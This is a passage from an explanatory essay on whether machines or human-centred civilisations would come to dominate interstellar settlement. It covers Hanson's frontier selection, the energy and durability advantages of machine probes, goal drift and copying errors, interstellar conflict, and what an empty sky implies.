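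This means the model implies much less about civilisations in general. If the frontier is 100 light years deep and has advanced 10,000 light years, it contains only about 3% of settled space. Selection for speed would be intense there, but in the other 97%, the way of life would depend largely on which settlers happened to stay.

Hanson thinks there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. They could fail if a strong government controlled the first departures, but it would have to act early because it could never catch settlers with a long enough lead. Strong government is one of the three things Assadi thinks could stop competition. Hanson's assumption about empty oases might also be wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting work now on a legal framework for claims to resources in space, though there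 would have to be some way to enforce it far from home.

### Why machines would travel better than people

Hanson's seeds might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship, but he does not expect them to be starships with human crews. A crew needs air, food, medicine, heavy shielding and a society that holds together for centuries. Sergey Ivliev argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a machine can lie dormant on the way, and that its makers can send many and accept that most will fail.

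A small machine also needs far less energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much as the sunlight that reaches a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. A 10,000-tonne ship full of settlers moving at the same speed would need a million times as much, nearly as much energy as humanity now uses in a month.

A seed's toughness matters even more than its weight. Suppose the risk per light year is constant and only one seed in a trillion survives a journey. Halving the risk raises the survival rate to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to one in a thousand. Hanson therefore expects settlers at the frontier to devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher, and a living body is hard to toughen. Machines would also have more places to settle. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio point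 out in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (Scientific American, 2024) that electronic minds need neither liquid water nor an atmosphere, and might even prefer zero gravity.

This is probably the strongest case for machine-based cognition as a competitive advantage, because it rests on the physical needs of bodies rather than on a forecast of how well machines would govern. A civilisation run by people could launch machine seeds and keep control at home. But it couldn't supervise a colony 100 light years away, where the answer to a question would take 200 years to arrive. Unless people travelled with the seeds or grew up at the destination, machines would have to make the main decisions there.

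A possible compromise is to send people as software. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that emulation could preserve whole human minds, which others could consult about future choices. A colony with such minds would contain no biological brains, but people could still hold the veto if an emulation of a person counts as a person.

### Expanding first and spending later

In 2012, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, argued that settlers who value more than speed could compete almost as well as those who don't, even though Hanson's frontier seems to put them at a disadvantage. If one civilisation wants to fill star systems with people living happy lives and its neighbour only wants to spread, the first can expand at nearly full speed and put off creating those lives until it can reach no more empty systems.

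The probe only has to carry an instruction to change course later. A probe able to build colonies would already hold an enormous amount of software and data, so the instruction might add a billionth to its storage and slow it by a trillionth. After the rival had travelled 10 billion light years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

Whether such a handicap matters depends on how much room there is. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that a settled region, unlike an economy, can't keep growing exponentially, because settlers take up space. If a frontier moves at a constant speed, the volume behind it grows with the cube of time. A civilisation that spreads 10% faster than a distant rival therefore ends up with about 33% more space, and its percentage lead doesn't grow over time.

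The advantage is greater when the two are neighbours, because the faster one can cut off the slower. Suppose they start at the same time, d light years apart, and one spreads k times as fast as the other. If seeds can fly past occupied stars and the first to arrive keeps each system, the slower civilisation gets a sphere with this radius and the faster one gets everything outside it:

k × d / (k² − 1)

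| Advantage of the faster civilisation | Radius of the slower one's territory, if they start 10 light years apart |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52 light years |
| 1% | 500 light years |
| One part in a million | 5 million light years |
| One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light years |

The expansion of the universe puts galaxies more than roughly 16 billion light years away permanently out of reach. A civilisation with a handicap of a trillionth would therefore keep about half of everything within reach, the same share as with no handicap, but one with a 1% handicap would keep only a small part of one galaxy.

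The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a human veto would limit a civilisation's territory. If human review added a year to each 300-year hop, the slower civilisation's territory would have a radius of about 1,500 light years. If the review took a single day per hop, the radius would be about 550,000 light years, several times the width of the Milky Way. Machines' thinking speed, which matters so much in missile defence, matters little on a voyage of centuries. The weight and fragility of its reviewers would hurt a human-centred lineage more, though emulations would largely avoid that problem.

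In 2013, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued more generally that anyone who cares about the distant future has reasons to survive, gather resources and defend them, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. Selection would therefore give an egoist no advantage over an altruist who planned equally far ahead.

Christiano thinks evolution has worked differently so far because animals don't reason backwards from distant goals and parents can't reliably pass on their values. Machines might overcome both limits. If they did, selection would favour patience, and people who cared only about their own near future would lose influence to those who cared about what happened in a thousand years.

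This reply applies to values, which can be carried as data, but not to biological brains, which would be among the first things that racing settlers left behind. Settlers could carry genomes and instructions for raising people at the end, but those people might appear billions of years after machines had made all the important decisions. Human control would also lapse during the journey unless emulations exercised it.

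### Goal drift and copying errors

The plan fails if the instruction changes on the way. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik thinks preserving goals is probably very difficult. He accepts that planning agents would try hard to keep their goals, since an agent that loves books would not want to become one that burns them. He also grants that goals might drift for a long time and then settle permanently.

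A future civilisation may have no single list of goals to protect. If its behaviour emerges from many interacting parts, as a human society's does, any change in the parts can change what the whole pursues. Software also makes goals easier to edit, so they might drift faster than human values have.

Self-improvement adds another danger because even a tiny risk accumulates over many modifications. If each modification has a one-in-a-million chance of altering a system's goals, the goals have a 37% chance of surviving a million modifications and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving ten million. A system could avoid this by proving that each change preserves its goals, but Tomasik doubts that anyone could do this for systems that learn as messily as today's do. Competitors in a hurry might also skip the proof.

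Tomasik replied directly to Christiano's later argument, from 2014, that machine intelligence might stabilise each group's share of wealth and influence. He objected that some investments do better than others, wars destroy some groups' property more than others', and coalitions seize what they can. These events would leave a group's expected influence roughly unchanged, as Christiano pointed out in reply to some of the objections. Drift in a group's goals is a more serious problem, because the group could keep its share but use it for something its founders would have hated.

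Drift would be especially harmful at the frontier, because selection would act on the results. Most random changes to a probe's goals would probably make it useless. But deleting the instruction to stop and create something worthwhile would not put the probe at a disadvantage, and might make it slightly faster. If such changes happened often enough, settlers who valued only expansion would gradually take over the frontier, even if no civilisation had ever launched any.

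Simple copying errors are the easier part of this problem. Suppose a probe carries an exabyte of software and data, or 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, and copies it about as accurately as a cell copies DNA, with one error in ten billion. Each new probe would contain about 800 million errors. If it carried five copies and took a majority vote on every bit, an error would get through only when at least three copies were wrong in the same place. On average, this would happen less than once for every ten billion new probes. This assumes errors are independent, so a flaw in the voting system or one burst of radiation could still let errors through. Redundancy also can't prevent changes the machines make on purpose, for example to cope with unfamiliar materials.

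The number of generations matters as much as the error rate. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 10 light years takes 10,000 generations, which gives selection ample opportunity to act. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which needs few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an extreme version by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who argue that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and send probes to every star in its galaxy. Every colony would be only a few copies removed from the founders, so there would be almost no opportunity for evolution.

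Settlers that copied themselves faithfully, or went through few generations, would preserve whatever the earliest successful launchers had chosen. Selection could still favour some launchers over others, but it could not gradually turn their descendants into something else. A human-centred civilisation that was first to launch sufficiently reliable probes might therefore shape a galaxy.

### Attack, defence and isolation

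Arriving first at a star system gives a civilisation little advantage if a stronger one can take the system later. Hanson thinks conquest would rarely be worthwhile, because even a moderately developed colony could draw on the resources of its whole star system, while an attacker would have only what it had carried between the stars. If he is right, most selection between the stars would have to come from races to settle empty systems, whereas in Turchin's account of early states much of it came from wars of conquest.

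Destroying another civilisation may be much easier than conquering it. A 1,000-tonne projectile at a tenth of the speed of light has the energy of more than 100,000 megatons of TNT, far more than all the world's nuclear weapons. A civilisation might attack out of fear or to stop a rival from expanding, even though it would gain no territory. Selection would then favour civilisations that were hard to find and hit. Machines would have another advantage because they could scatter through deep space, while biological people would be easier to find if they stayed on planets.

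If defence turns out to be stronger, a human-centred civilisation could keep its home systems indefinitely, but, as on Earth, its share of the total would still shrink if others took everything unclaimed.

Competition between civilisations in distant galaxies would eventually end. The expansion of the universe is carrying these galaxies apart, and in the very distant future not even light will pass between groups of galaxies that are not bound to each other by gravity. Our group consists of the Milky Way, Andromeda and dozens of smaller galaxies. Once the groups are isolated, a civilisation that controls one of them will have no outside rivals, however inefficient it is, though competition within the group could continue.

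### Whether a few expanders would be enough

Some writers doubt that advanced civilisations would expand. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading, with a "city-state", which stays near its home star and tries to use its resources as efficiently as possible. He argues that people spread across the Earth because of biological drives to reproduce and fill new habitats, and that minds without biology would lose those drives. He suggests that something like Dick's Intelligence Principle, the drive to improve knowledge and intelligence, would replace them.

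Ćirković also argues that advanced civilisations would not need an empire. Fusion in a star releases less than 1% of its mass as energy, while the gravity of the dead star could supply at least ten times as much. A civilisation could therefore live near home long after its sun had burned out. A compact civilisation would also think better, because signals take longer to travel between distant parts. An empire would need large forces, which its rulers could turn against their own citizens.

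Rees and Livio reach a similar conclusion from the claim that natural selection will not drive posthuman evolution. They write that electronic minds might last for a billion years, leading "quiet, contemplative lives". Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests instead that intelligent species die out because they have too few children, and that their machines, being unconscious tools, then stop working. But a machine doesn't need consciousness to follow an instruction to copy itself.

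All these accounts may be right about most civilisations but wrong about which ones fill the galaxy. Suppose 999 civilisations out of 1,000 each stay in one star system, while the last spreads at 1% of the speed of light. It could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. The typical civilisation would still be a city-state, but nearly every inhabited system would belong to the expander. This outcome requires colonies to resemble their founders, but not to inherit a drive to expand.

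In 2021, Hanson and three colleagues built this asymmetry into their model of "grabby aliens". They distinguish loud civilisations, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy, from quiet ones, which do not. Loud civilisations can end up holding most of the occupied space even if they are a small minority. The model does not specify what kind of mind runs a civilisation, so it supports the prediction of machine-based cognition only when combined with a separate argument that machines travel better.

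Ćirković's best answer is that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire, an idea he credits to Parkinson. He expects them to monitor the galaxy with small probes, so they might notice the attempt. But to stop it, they would need forces near every star from which an expander could set out, and that would require a kind of expansion.

The point about a few expanders also depends on there being enough civilisations for a rare kind to turn up. If only three ever arise in a galaxy and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of expanding, there is a 99.7% chance that none will. But a civilisation that lasts a billion years could change its mind about expanding, and a breakaway group could leave without everyone else's agreement.

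Ivliev uses this argument against the idea that AI would rationally choose to stay at home. He expects at least some civilisations to send archives, genomes and repair machines to other stars in case of a disaster at home. A civilisation that launched one probe a year could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years in 10,000 years. If each successful probe then built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

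Ivliev thinks these outposts would be hard to see. They would use little energy, spend long periods dormant and limit their own reproduction, because uncontrolled copying would be dangerous. This is a sensible policy for one civilisation, but assuming that every lineage follows it is nearly as strong as assuming that none expands. The argument about a few expanders applies here too, since a single lineage that ignored the limits could use the resources the careful ones had left unused. A careful lineage could also do this if a copying error or a deliberate change removed its limit on reproduction.

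### What the absence of visible civilisations shows

Astronomers have found no sign of such an expander. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars that found none with as much as 1% of its light blocked by material at about room temperature. Ivliev cites a search that found no obvious case of a galaxy turning much of its starlight into waste heat. There has been plenty of time for an expander to start, since the median rocky planet in our galaxy is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth, according to research that Ćirković cites.

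This is good evidence that no old, energy-hungry civilisation has filled our part of the galaxy and stayed. It is much weaker evidence about how civilisations behave, because there may have been none nearby. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that advanced civilisations generally expand rather than stay at home, and separately a 50% chance that no other civilisation ever arose near enough to reach us. If expansion would have been visible, seeing no sign of it lowers the probability of general expansion from 50% to 33%. If they were instead 90% sure that no other civilisation had arisen nearby, that probability falls only to about 47%.

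Our position also biases the evidence. If expanding civilisations prevent new ones from arising in the space they take, observers like us could arise only outside that space. We would then see an empty region around us even if expanders were common elsewhere. We might also see one after a wave of settlers had passed through, if Hanson's original picture is right and few stayed behind.

An empty sky can't show whether machines outcompete people, because neither has visibly arrived. Ivliev suggests looking for small, inactive probes on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits. If careful searches found nothing, that would count against expansion that is hard to detect as well as more conspicuous expansion. Finding a probe would show that some civilisation had expanded by machine, but might not show whether its makers were still in charge at launch.
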